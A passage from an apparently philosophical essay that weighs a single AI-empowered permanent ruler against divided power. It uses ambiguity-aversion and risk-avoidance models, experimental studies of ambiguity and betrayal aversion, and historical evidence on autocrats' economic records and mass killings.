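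A precaution may also sacrifice other goods. Madison argued that any power to advance the public happiness includes a discretion that officials can abuse. Vermeule concludes from this that the best level of abuse is above zero. That is sensible for officials whom voters can remove, but much less persuasive for a permanent ruler, since a single abuse might last forever.

The most damaging objection is that a precaution can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Hamilton warned that without a strong union, the American states would become rivals, raise armies against each other, and strengthen their executives until they drifted towards monarchy. He told the Philadelphia Convention that a weak government must sometimes exceed its limits, and that "Rome was obliged to create dictators". A modern version of the argument is that elaborate checks on a president can block necessary reforms until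 a frustrated public accepts a dictator who promises to remove the checks. Vermeule cites evidence from Latin America but says that it is contested, because already unstable countries may be more likely to adopt presidential systems. He adds that, on precautionary reasoning, even an uncertain danger of dictatorship could justify weakening the separation of powers.

According to the last group of objections, people can wait for an abuse to occur and then remedy it. Courts can do this for many official wrongs, and case-by-case remedies may have fewer drawbacks than general bans. But nobody could remedy the abuses of a ruler who has permanent control. This is the main reason precaution is easier to justify in the choice of ruler than in most of Vermeule's cases, although a ruinous war under divided power would be just as hard to remedy.

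Some people accept that weighing every danger is ideal, but still want precautionary rules because officials are biased. Vermeule replies that all sides are biased. People who fear tyrants may exaggerate the danger of central control, and people who expect to share in that control may understate it. He also accepts that an even-handed assessment might recommend strict precautions in particular cases. A ban on permanent rule by one person could well be one of them, but its supporters would have to compare it with what happens when divided power fails.

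Another common precautionary argument is that whoever proposes something new bears the burden of proof. That burden seems to fall on the would-be ruler, because power over the world is divided today. But a world in which many parties hold advanced AI would also be new, and nobody has shown that it is safe.

### Four reversals

If Hamilton's argument is right and a breakdown of divided power usually ends in a dictatorship or a ruinous war, −100 may be a more accurate value for a breakdown than −20. The table shows how this change and three others affect the choice of someone who follows maxmin expected utility. Each line changes one thing in the original example, except the last, which adds an option to the example as changed in either of the first two lines.

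| Change | Lowest value, single ruler | Lowest value, divided power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 20 | Divided power |
| Breakdown is worth −100 | −10 | −20 | Single ruler |
| The chance that divided power holds may be as low as 0.1 | −10 | −12 | Single ruler |
| The ruler is certain to be worth 25 | 25 | 20 | Single ruler |
| Either of the first two changes, plus the option of a certain 0 | −10 | −20 or −12 | The certain 0 |

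The ranking switches if a breakdown is worse than −80 or if the lowest reasonable chance that divided power holds is below 0.125. Neither change is extreme. Someone who doubts that several powers with advanced AI could coexist for centuries might easily accept a chance that low.

In these two cases the ruler also does better at the top of the range. Divided power is worth at most 44 with breakdown at −100 and at most 52 with the lower chance, while the ruler may be worth 90. The ruler is therefore the better choice under α-maxmin, however pessimistic the chooser is, and under the smooth ambiguity model with equal weight on the two ends of each range. Divided power could become the better choice only through better evidence about breakdowns or measures that make them rarer and less destructive, not through more caution.

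The ruler who is certain to be worth 25 wins because the chooser knows what she will get, even though he is mediocre. Maxmin expected utility therefore favors familiarity, and it favors division only when division is the more familiar arrangement. This reversal depends on strong pessimism, since under α-maxmin the ruler comes out ahead only if α is above about 0.84.

No real ruler is that predictable, and unchecked power might change even a person with a long record. But a would-be ruler only needs to persuade people that his worst plausible performance is slightly better than that of divided power. He would do this better by promising modest results that anyone can check than by promising paradise.

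### Preferring an empty future

The last line of the table is the most disturbing. If a future without people is worth 0, a chooser who follows maxmin expected utility would prefer it to both arrangements, even though a future under the ruler might be worth as much as 90. It is unclear whether this refutes the rule or only shows that the numbers are wrong.

The numbers are open to challenge. The theorem behind the rule fixes utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, so an empty future need not have a value of zero. Many people would rate the loss of every later generation far below zero, and if they rate it below −10, the ruler is preferable. An empty future would probably also result from billions of deaths, which are bad in themselves. Even if an empty future is valued at zero, the ruler would be preferable if his chance of good values were at least 0.51, since his lowest expected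 value would then be 2.

People who aren't ambiguity-averse can also prefer the empty future. Someone who was sure that the ruler's chance of having good values was exactly 0.45 would expect a value of −10, so under ordinary expected utility theory she should prefer the empty future, which has a value of 0. If a terrible ruler is as bad as a good one is good, that preference isn't obviously unreasonable.

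But changing the numbers only changes when the problem arises. With the empty future at −50, the chooser would still prefer it to the ruler if the chance of good values might be below 0.25. This holds even if that chance might also be as high as 1, because the top of the range doesn't affect her choice under this rule.

Less extreme rules mostly avoid this result. In the first two cases, a chooser who uses α-maxmin prefers the ruler to a certain 0 at any α below 0.9. In the smooth ambiguity model with equal weight on the two ends, she prefers the ruler unless θ is above about 0.07. A person that averse to ambiguity would accept a known 10% chance of the prize instead of a bet on the urn that is either all red or all black. The empty future is therefore a good reason to reject maxmin expected utility as a complete guide to a choice of this size, but a weak objection to milder ambiguity aversion.

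Gardiner's version also avoids the result, because of Rawls's second condition. A person who cares about good futures does not care "very little" for gains above an empty one, so the principle doesn't require her to choose it. But she also cares about gains above −20, so the principle doesn't require her to choose divided power either.

### Risk avoidance as an alternative

The case of the predictable but mediocre ruler suggests that unknown probabilities may not be what people fear most about tyrants. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) makes a similar point about worst-case arguments in general. It distinguishes two foundations for them, ambiguity aversion and *risk avoidance*. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Buchak concludes that it is the better foundation both for the precautionary principle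 and for Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off, because it correctly identifies which ethical facts should matter to people who hold these views.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives a formula for risk avoidance. For an option with two possible outcomes, the value is

worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome and *r* is a function that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a 70% chance of the better outcome counts as only 49%. Buchak's example is a choice between music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1. Music school is slightly better in expected utility, by 1 to 0.99. With *p*², law school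 wins easily, by 0.98 to 0.1.

The utilities in the running example were supposed to include proper caution about known odds already. Buchak denies that utilities alone can capture an attitude to risk, and the example supports this, because no single replacement for the bad ruler's −100 gives the same results as *p*². The replacement would have to be −190 when the chance of good values is 0.45, −240 when it is 0.7, and −290 when it is 0.95. In the following comparison, the numbers therefore measure how good each future is before any allowance for risk. The risk-avoidant chooser uses *p*² and the midpoint of any range.

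| Case | Maxmin: ruler | Maxmin: divided power | Risk avoidance: ruler | Risk avoidance: divided power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −10 | 20 | −2 | 19.2 |
| Both chances known to be 0.7 | 40 | 36 | −2 | 19.2 |
| Ruler's chance of good values known to be 0.625 | 25 | 20 | −21.9 | 19.2 |
| Breakdown is worth −100 | −10 | −20 | −2 | −21.6 |
| Divided power holds with a chance of 0.1 to 0.9 | −10 | −12 | −2 | 0 |

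The second and third cases separate the two attitudes. Once the odds are known, the ambiguity-averse chooser has no ambiguity left to avoid and picks the ruler, despite a 30% or even a 37.5% chance of permanent tyranny. The risk-avoidant chooser still picks divided power. Most opponents of a single ruler would surely agree with her, since they would not be reassured to learn that experts had established a 37.5% chance of a terrible ruler. On this evidence, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* is right that risk avoidance drives the fear of tyranny. Slight risk avoidance is enough to favor divided power. At the midpoints of the original example, a chooser prefers it if she gives a 70% chance a weight of less than 66.7%.

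Attitudes to risk also matter most in cases like the choice of a permanent ruler. Buchak explains that they make little difference to a long series of small gambles, because the results average out, but a large difference to a single gamble whose outcomes are far apart. She recommends that policymakers who don't know other people's attitudes presume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. This would strengthen the case for divided power in the original example. It is less clear how to apply the presumption to future people who would exist under only one of the two arrangements.

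Risk avoidance does not always favor divided power over a single ruler. If a breakdown is worth −100, a risk-avoidant chooser still prefers the ruler. The chooser would also prefer a ruler who was certain to be worth 25, because there would be no risk to avoid. With *p*², a ruler is better than the empty future, which is worth a certain 0, only if the chance of good values is above about 0.71. When a breakdown is worth −100, the chooser therefore prefers the empty future to both the ruler and divided power.

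She also needs a probability to put into the formula, and using the midpoints was only a convention. If she has only a range, she must still decide how to treat the remaining ignorance, so ambiguity aversion still matters. She could combine the two attitudes by applying *p*² at the least favourable end of each range. In the original example, the ruler is then worth −59.5 and divided power 0. Divided power also stays ahead when its chance of holding may be as low as 0.1, at −19.2 against the ruler's −59.5, which undoes one of the reversals. When a breakdown is worth −100, the two are almost equal, at −59.5 for the ruler and −60 for divided power. The drawback of so much caution is that divided power is now worth no more than an empty future, even in the original example.

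## Experiments on how people treat unknown probabilities

The formal rules don't specify how cautious the chooser should be, and in the running example the result depends on the degree of caution. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people react to unknown probabilities. Most copy Ellsberg's two-colour urn, which gives the participant a moderate chance of winning a small prize. People often behave differently when the chance is small, or when they might lose money instead of winning it.

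### Gains, losses and long shots

*Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) surveys these experiments. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) summarises earlier findings that people tend to avoid ambiguity about moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it about unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. If this pattern applied to rulers, most people who saw a terrible ruler as an unlikely loss would dislike not knowing the odds.

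People also treat gains and losses differently outside urn experiments. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found this difference in bets on stock indices. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion everywhere for gains but much weaker aversion for losses.

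Because earlier studies used different methods for different kinds of bet, Kocher and colleagues tested 501 people with a single design. Participants each received €20 and chose a colour before learning what it was for, so that they couldn't suspect the experimenters of rigging the bag against them. An opaque bag held 100 chips in an unknown mix of up to two or up to ten colours. Participants first chose between betting on their colour from this bag and betting on a bag with a known share of that colour, either 50% or 10%. They then went through a list of known shares to identify the known chance they found as good as the unknown one. Each person saw only one kind of bet.

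| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Neutral about ambiguity | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out neutral people | Known chance they found equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 15% | 43% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 65% | 43% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 71% | 15% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 28% | 15% |

In the full sample, only Ellsberg's own case showed aversion. Most people were neutral in every case, although the test also classified slightly averse people as neutral. The rest followed the survey's pattern closely, but they numbered only 17 to 26 for each bet. The published version's milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), is probably a fairer description.

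When there was a small chance of a loss, the full sample leaned towards the unknown bag, even though the people who weren't neutral leaned away from it. So the neutral people must have chosen the unknown bag far more often than not, which is odd if they were indifferent.

A ruler could do good as well as harm, so a bet that can win or lose money is a closer match. The bet that most resembles a small chance of a terrible ruler had a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. For this bet, 58% of participants chose the unknown bag, which is not clearly different from an even split. On the list, however, the typical participant treated the unknown chance of losing as equivalent to a known 12%, a small but statistically significant sign of aversion.

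### Why one α doesn't fit

These results make it hard to measure a person's α once and apply it to every choice. In the two-colour bag, the share of the chosen colour could be anything from 0 to 100%, so a follower of α-maxmin acts as if her chance of winning were 1 − α and her chance of losing were α. The typical non-neutral person matched both to a known 43%, which gives an α of 0.57 for the gain and 0.43 for the loss.

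With ten colours, α also depends on which mixes she takes seriously. She might think that her colour could have any share at all, or she might think that it could have at most 20%, twice its fair share:

| Bet | α if any share is possible | α if the share is at most twice the fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 50% chance of losing | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10% chance of winning | 0.85 | 0.25 |
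| 10% chance of losing | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The figures are rough because each row describes a different small group. Still, α varies within both columns. It would also vary under any other range that treats the two colours alike, because α must be above one half in the first row and below one half in the second.

In the running example, divided power wins only if α is above 0.56. Based on the right-hand column, a chooser would pick divided power if she saw a terrible ruler as an unlikely loss (α = 0.75). She would pick the ruler if she saw a terrible one as a loss about as likely as not (0.43), or a good one as a long shot (0.25). This is strange advice because it makes ambiguity count in the ruler's favor once people become pessimistic about his values.

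The model also doesn't determine which row applies, because it has no fixed line between gains and losses. Someone who expects divided power to hold would see a good ruler as a gain of 40 and a bad one as a loss of 160, but someone who expects a war that leaves everyone at −100 would not see any ruler as a loss.

The results in the two rows with 10% chances may have a simpler explanation than a taste for or against ambiguity. They may reflect what economists call *likelihood insensitivity*, which means not distinguishing enough between levels of likelihood. Someone who treats an unknown 10% chance as if it were closer to 50% will overrate both a small chance of winning and a small chance of losing, as the matching figures of 15% suggest. If so, people avoid the unlikely loss for the same reason that they like the long shot, and neither reaction is evidence of deliberate caution.

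People's attitudes to ambiguity differ so much that even an accurate average would describe few of them. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, questioned a broad population sample about financial markets and climate change in six waves. They sorted people into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One type was averse to ambiguity and another sought it.

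According to *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, several experiments confirmed that people seek ambiguity for unlikely gains. These experiments used likelihoods between 10% and 30%, so much rarer events need separate evidence. One of the experiments, by Ert and Trautmann, also found that unlikely ambiguous bets became less attractive once people had experience of them, but nobody can get such experience with permanent rulers.

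### When the risk comes from another person

Unlike an urn, a ruler has intentions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat a risk from another person like an equal risk from chance. A participant could take $10 for certain or hand the decision to an anonymous partner, who could give each of them $15 or keep $22 and leave the participant with $8. In a second version, a lottery determined which of these outcomes occurred, and the partner was passive. In a third, the participant faced the lottery without a partner.

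Nobody knew the chance of the good outcome. Participants stated the lowest chance at which they would give up the certain $10. If the actual chance was lower than the one they stated, they received the $10. The best strategy was therefore to answer honestly. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would answer 29%.

| Who or what decides | Participants deciding | Average chance required |
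|---|---|---|
| The partner | 31 | 54% |
| A lottery that also pays a partner | 29 | 32% |
| A lottery that pays only the participant | 25 | 37% |

People required a much better chance when the partner decided than when the lottery did. Wariness of partners cannot explain this gap, although it was justified, since only 9 of 31 (29%) behaved generously. The researchers set the lottery to the same 29%, and in any case they asked what chance people would require, whatever they expected.

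*Betrayal aversion* later reported a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People again generally required a higher probability of a good outcome when it depended on another person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points in Brazil, Switzerland and the United States.

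Bohnet and Zeckhauser's explanation is that a bad outcome hurts more when it comes from betrayal. Someone who values money at face value and requires a 32% chance of the good outcome is treating the $8 from the bad outcome as if it were $7.65. If she requires 54%, she is treating it as $4.13. The difference of about $3.50 is a rough estimate, based on the averages, of the cost of betrayal, and it is half of the $7 gap between the good and bad outcomes.

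If people minded betrayal in politics in the same proportion, a bad ruler would be worth −200 instead of −100. If treachery also caused the breakdown of divided power, that breakdown would be worth −60 instead of −20. At the midpoints of the running example, the ruler is then worth 10 and divided power 24. The ranking would switch even if betrayal lowered the value of a bad outcome by only about a ninth of the gap between good and bad outcomes. Experiments with a few dollars are weak evidence about the fate of a society, but betrayal aversion clearly favours divided power in this example.

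Aversion to betrayal wouldn't be ambiguity aversion, however. A person who hates betrayal will hate it just as much when she knows the odds, so her dislike should be counted in the utilities. Betrayal also presupposes trust, so a ruler who seized power against people's will cannot betray them in the same sense as one they chose.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, consider whether attitudes to ambiguity about other people's conduct, rather than betrayal aversion, might explain the results. Participants in the first experiment did not know how many partners were generous. Their answers shouldn't have depended on this, but some participants may have added a margin for the ambiguity anyway. The difference matters for rulers because good evidence about a candidate would shrink a margin for ambiguity but not the pain of betrayal.

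An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (2018), measures people's attitudes to ambiguity separately from their beliefs about whether others will repay trust. It reports that people trust less when they are more averse to ambiguity and more when they are more optimistic about others. Those who distinguish poorly between levels of likelihood are less likely to act on their beliefs.

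The paper also finds that trustworthy people trust more, because they believe that others are like them. If untrustworthy people tend to seek control, this belief will lead trustworthy citizens to overrate the candidates for permanent ruler.

### Negotiators at the Paris climate conference

Most of these participants were students, and people who make policy may react differently. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities. Berger and Bosetti later ran a similar experiment with 189 students in Italy.

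Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns, and could say she was indifferent. The first held 100 balls in an unknown mix. For the second, one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black. For the third, a fair coin flip determined whether the balls were all red or all black.

| Urn | Policymakers who preferred the known urn | Students who preferred the known urn |
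|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | 57.5% | 70.4% |
| Two experts disagree | 51% | 62% |
| A coin decides | 30% | 17% |

The urn with the two experts most resembles choosing a ruler, where one adviser might be sure that a candidate is good and another sure that he is dangerous. About half of the policymakers avoided this urn, but 20% preferred it to the known urn.

Berger and Bosetti included the coin urn to test whether ambiguity aversion is just a failure to calculate the odds. The chance of winning from that urn is exactly 50%, so someone who avoids it has either miscalculated or dislikes having two stages of chance. Among participants who were indifferent about the coin urn, 22 of 41 policymakers and 93 of 134 students still avoided the urn with the unknown mix. Many people therefore avoid ambiguity without making this mistake.

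The mistake is still relevant, though. Among policymakers who were neutral about ambiguity, 77% were also indifferent about the coin, compared with 41% of the rest. Once Berger and Bosetti controlled for how people reacted to the disagreeing experts, indifference about the coin no longer helped to predict neutrality, but in a sample this small, that is weak evidence of no link.

The negotiators did worse with the coin than the other delegates, since only 35% of them were indifferent about it, compared with 70% of the others. But they were about as likely as the others to be neutral about the unknown mix (30% and 24%). These results don't suggest that negotiators are free of the attitudes Ellsberg described.

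Other experiments find much less aversion among ordinary participants. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) reports that a large majority were neutral toward ambiguity, many others made choices that fitted no consistent attitude, and few were averse to ambiguity or sought it. Estimates of the share of people who are ambiguity averse therefore range from a small minority to 70%, even for bets on gains. Differences in experimental design must account for much of this range, since none of the groups studied was unusual enough to explain it.

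### Groups and choices that affect others

Keeping power divided would take a joint effort, which would be wasted if too few people joined in. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues studied a game with this structure in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*. In the game, a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. In some groups, members did not know the probabilities that governed the chance of success and the effort required. A model with maxmin preferences predicts that people contribute more in that case. In a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain, the average effect on contributions was zero.

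Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers facing problems such as climate change need not worry too much about ambiguity. An average effect of zero could also arise if ambiguity-averse people gave more and ambiguity-seeking people gave less, but that would contradict the maxmin prediction just as much. A government shouldn't expect people to work harder against a seizure of power just because its probability is unknown.

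Anyone who chooses between a ruler and divided power also chooses for others. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's two lotteries are slightly relevant here, because in one of them the participant's decision also determined what a stranger received. People required about the same chance of winning in both. But the stranger received $22 if the participant lost and $15 if the participant won, so the two never lost together, whereas a ruler's bad values would harm the chooser and nearly everyone else.

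### Small stakes

In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, participants making loss bets could lose at most the €20 they had just received. At the Paris conference, a correct bet paid €50, but only one respondent in 50 would play for real money. These designs can show the direction of an attitude toward ambiguity and compare it across situations. Kocher and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the attitude's absolute size, because it depends on details of the method.

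Evidence on whether laboratory attitudes match behaviour outside the laboratory is mixed, according to Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey. Berger and Bosetti cite some studies that found a match, but call the evidence relatively scarce. They add that policymakers may behave differently in their own field, where they feel competent. Psychologists have found that people often like to bet on their own judgement in areas they know well. A politician who thinks she is a good judge of character might be happy to bet on a candidate but still avoid betting on Ellsberg's urn.

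Some evidence on what happens as stakes grow comes from *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), which found that as people become better off, their aversion to an ambiguous gamble of fixed size falls, while their aversion to one worth a fixed *proportion* of what they have stays the same. The exponential φ from the smooth ambiguity model doesn't fit this pattern, because with it higher stakes push the chooser towards maxmin. A logarithmic φ does fit, but it needs positive values. If the worst future counts as zero, every value in the running example rises by 100. With equal weight on the two ends of each range, divided power is then ahead by about 35 to 31 on the original scale. Making the stakes 100 times higher doesn't change the ranking or move the chooser closer to maxmin.

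This version is a better guess about large stakes than the exponential one, and it supports moderate rather than extreme caution. But it extrapolates from small cash prizes to the future of a whole society, and its result depends on which outcome is counted as zero.

### From common attitudes to justified ones

Even perfect measurements would describe only what people do. Defenders of ambiguity aversion argue that common attitudes deserve some weight because careful people keep them. Some of the theorists Ellsberg asked kept them, and many of Berger and Bosetti's participants avoided the unknown urn even though they handled the coin correctly. Berger and Bosetti take this as support for using ambiguity models to advise governments. They cite an argument by Gilboa and others that such a person can think about probabilities perfectly well but recognises that expected utility theory requires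 more information than she has.

Gilboa and others also distinguish two meanings of "rational". A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. In the running example, neither arrangement is better under every reasonable pair of probabilities, so neither choice is likely to meet the first standard. An ambiguity-averse person who picks divided power could meet the second, but so could someone who picks the ruler and is unmoved by objections. Meeting the second standard shows at most that ambiguity aversion is permissible, and its supporters need a stronger conclusion if they want to restrain people who don't share it.

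Critics answer that ambiguity aversion has irrational consequences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom Berger and Bosetti cite, object that it can make people avoid information. In Raiffa's coin example, seeing how the coin landed replaces an even chance with an ambiguous bet, so an ambiguity-averse chooser would rather not look. This makes ambiguity aversion a questionable basis for choosing a ruler.

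Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion mainly comes from the discomfort of thinking about unanswered questions. If they are right, someone who avoids a ruler with unknown values is partly sparing herself an unpleasant thought, and her discomfort is trivial compared with what happens to everyone who lives under the arrangement. A defender of the aversion could plausibly reply that the discomfort draws attention to a real gap in the evidence, just as fear draws attention to danger. But then the gap is the reason for caution, and people need an argument about how much caution it justifies.

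People treat unknown probabilities differently for gains and losses, which makes it harder to appeal to common attitudes. Participants know equally little about Kocher and colleagues' two-colour bag whether they might win €20 or lose it, so if ignorance justified caution, it should do so in both cases. Yet participants who weren't neutral tended to be cautious about gains and bold about losses. Someone who cites the caution as evidence of good judgement needs a reason for dismissing the boldness, and that reason can't be that caution is more common.

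Common attitudes might instead matter because a government should respect the preferences of the people it acts for, rational or not. But those preferences conflict. If a quarter of the population avoids ambiguity and another quarter seeks it, a government that follows either group overrides the other. Buchak's proposal to presume the most cautious reasonable attitude would favour the averse group, provided that their attitude is reasonable.

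## What the record of past rulers can and cannot tell us

Attitudes to ambiguity would not matter if evidence narrowed the ranges of probability enough. In the running example, a single ruler whose chance of good values lay between 0.8 and 0.9 would be worth at least 60, more than divided power is worth at any reasonable probability. If that chance lay between 0.5 and 0.55, the ruler would be worth at most 10, less than the lowest value of divided power. History is the obvious source of such evidence, because many people have held great power and economists have data on over a thousand of them.

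### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to tell how much difference a leader makes, because leaders often lose power when things are going badly. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the economy doesn't determine when such deaths happen. The data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. For 57 of the deaths, the study could compare growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after.

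On average, growth neither rose nor fell. The test was whether a country's growth changed more than it usually does, in either direction, as it should if leaders differ and those differences affect the economy.

| Leaders who died | Number | Variance of growth changes (normal = 1) | Effect of one standard deviation in leader quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 percentage points of growth a year |
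| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 percentage points a year |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | None detected |

China is one of the most dramatic cases. Its growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in the nine without political parties, but there was no sign of it in the fifteen with parties.

These samples are small. For all leaders together, one of the two main statistical tests narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, and 22 deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect among democratic leaders. Still, the pattern fits the running example's assumption that far more depends on the values of a single ruler than on those of any one person under divided power. The gap might be wider with AI, because a ruler with an AI workforce would not have a weak state. Jones and Olken found no effect in the poorest countries and suggest that weak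 states there may limit how much good or harm a leader can do.

None of this gives a value for *p*, the chance that the ruler has good values, or even identifies which past leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. If economists with decades of data can rarely tell which leaders were good for growth, a citizen who judges a candidate by the economy he once ran is probably giving him credit for luck.

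### Wider variation under autocracy

Other researchers have compared whole regimes. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, reports that the economist Dani Rodrik found less short-term volatility in democracies, and larger differences in growth among autocracies than among democracies. Using data on 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789, Knutsen confirmed that growth varies more under autocracy in both the short and the long term, across countries and within them.

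In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) found more very good and more very bad performers among autocracies than among democracies. They ranked 313 regimes that had lasted at least five years, and 35 of those in the top fifth for growth were autocracies, including China after Mao and South Korea in the 1980s. Health and education also varied more under autocracy.

Besley and Kudamatsu argue that autocracy works when insiders can remove a leader who performs badly and keep their own power afterwards. Consistent with this, leaders changed more often in the 35 successful autocracies than in the others. A ruler with decisive and lasting control through AI would have no such insiders to fear, so those 35 are poor examples for a supporter of such rule to cite.

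The closer comparison is with *personalist* autocracies, where power belongs to one person or a small elite. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Economic growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies and 2.31% in autocracies with working parties or other institutions, but only 1.37% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth leaves income 64% higher than it would otherwise be.

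The penalty is less certain than those averages suggest. Once Blattman and colleagues allowed for differences between countries and for earlier growth, the penalty was statistically significant in only three of their seven main comparisons. Scholars also disagree about which regimes were personalist, and the six measures used in the study are only weakly correlated. But the data might understate the penalty, because autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, according to The Loop's *Playing the long game*.

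Greater variation in growth rates under autocrats would justify some caution even if everyone knew the exact share of autocrats who govern well. An ambiguity-averse chooser needs to know how uncertain that share is, and she can't learn this from the spread of growth rates.

### Mass killing

Growth is also a poor measure of how bad a ruler can be. Under the Khmer Rouge, roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people died in less than four years. Most of the largest mass killings of the twentieth century took place under dictators, among them Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whom no court or rival party could stop.

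Mass killings by past dictators are strong evidence that unchecked power makes the worst outcomes possible, but weaker evidence about how likely they are. Most other dictators of the time killed far fewer people, and people remember the worst ones better. Any estimate depends on which dictators count as comparable. The rate of mass killing is high among those with a radical ideology and a capable state, but much lower if every general who seized power is included. Nobody knows which group an AI-empowered ruler would resemble, although he would certainly have a capable state.

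Elected governments have killed on a large scale too, and many of their victims had no vote. The United States held regular elections while it killed Native Americans and drove them off their land. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo absolutely, and his agents there used forced labour, mutilation and murder to collect rubber. Since he ruled both places at the same time, his values alone cannot explain why he treated Belgians so much better. The simplest explanation is that the Congolese, unlike the Belgians, couldn't stop him.

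### Results and values

Leopold's case shows why the record is hard to use. The running example depends on a ruler's values, but historians and economists mostly observe results, which also depend on the ruler's competence, the information he gets, and what other people will let him do.

China's economy grew very fast under Deng Xiaoping, and in 1989 the army killed protesters in Beijing. Anyone who judged his values by growth alone would miss the killings. It would also be a mistake to infer bad values from a disaster alone, because a well-meaning ruler can cause one. Blattman and colleagues describe a "dictator's dilemma", in which people censor themselves for fear of punishment and so deprive the ruler of information he needs. Dictators may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones.

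Suppose a historian established that exactly half of all past autocrats governed well. The share of them who had good values would still depend on how often each kind of ruler governs well:

| Rulers with good values who govern well | Rulers with bad values who govern well | Implied share with good values |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 100% |

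In the second row, for example, one third of 70% plus two thirds of 40% is 50%. The historian's finding is consistent with any share from none to all, and a larger sample of autocrats would not narrow that range. Only evidence about *why* rulers behaved as they did could narrow it, such as diaries, private orders and conduct when nobody was watching. This evidence is much harder to collect and compare than growth rates.

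### Rulers who needed their subjects

Many past rulers may have behaved tolerably only because they needed their subjects, and a ruler with advanced AI might not need his. Even a reliable estimate based on past rulers might therefore not apply to him.

Economists have a well-known theory of why it matters whether a ruler needs his people to produce wealth. As Besley and Kudamatsu recount, Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson compared a dictator to a "stationary bandit". A passing bandit takes everything, but one who expects to stay for years has a reason to help people prosper, because he can tax them later. A permanent ruler would expect to stay the longest, but if AI systems produced nearly all the wealth, the theory would give him no more reason to look after people than a passing bandit has.

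Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a related theory that leaders who need many supporters provide public goods, while those who need only a few give them private benefits. If so, autocracies with larger supporting coalitions should grow faster. Knutsen tested this prediction with a more direct measure of coalition size and found no such relationship among autocracies. He also found no growth benefit from stronger legislative limits on the ruler, although regimes with well-organised parties did grow faster.

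These results count against a simple rule that rulers treat people better the more supporters they need. They count less against the worry about AI, because every ruler in Knutsen's data needed somebody, so the data cannot cover a ruler who needs nobody. The Congo is closer to that case. Leopold needed the Congolese for their labour but not for their support or goodwill, and the need for labour alone did not make him treat them tolerably. A ruler with AI would not have even that reason to keep people alive, although he would also have no reason to force them to work.

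### Whether secure power improves rulers

That last point is the basis of an optimistic argument about AI-empowered rulers. On this view, most past cruelty came from insecurity, scarcity and bad information, and advanced AI could remove all three.

Kings who lost power often lost their lives and families too, so they had strong reasons to crush rivals early. Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs mainly for money, and some of the worst abuses may have come from nobles who faced ruin. A ruler with secure control and enormous wealth would have neither motive. Making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing, so even a little goodwill would be enough for him to do it.

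Ignorance has also killed huge numbers of people. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production. He did so by slaughtering so many animals that production then collapsed, which Khrushchev had not wanted. An honest and highly capable AI adviser would have warned Khrushchev. On the optimistic view, a ruler who spent centuries in safety, with such an adviser and plenty of critics, would gradually become a better person. If that is right, the saying that power corrupts applies to the struggle for power rather than to holding it.

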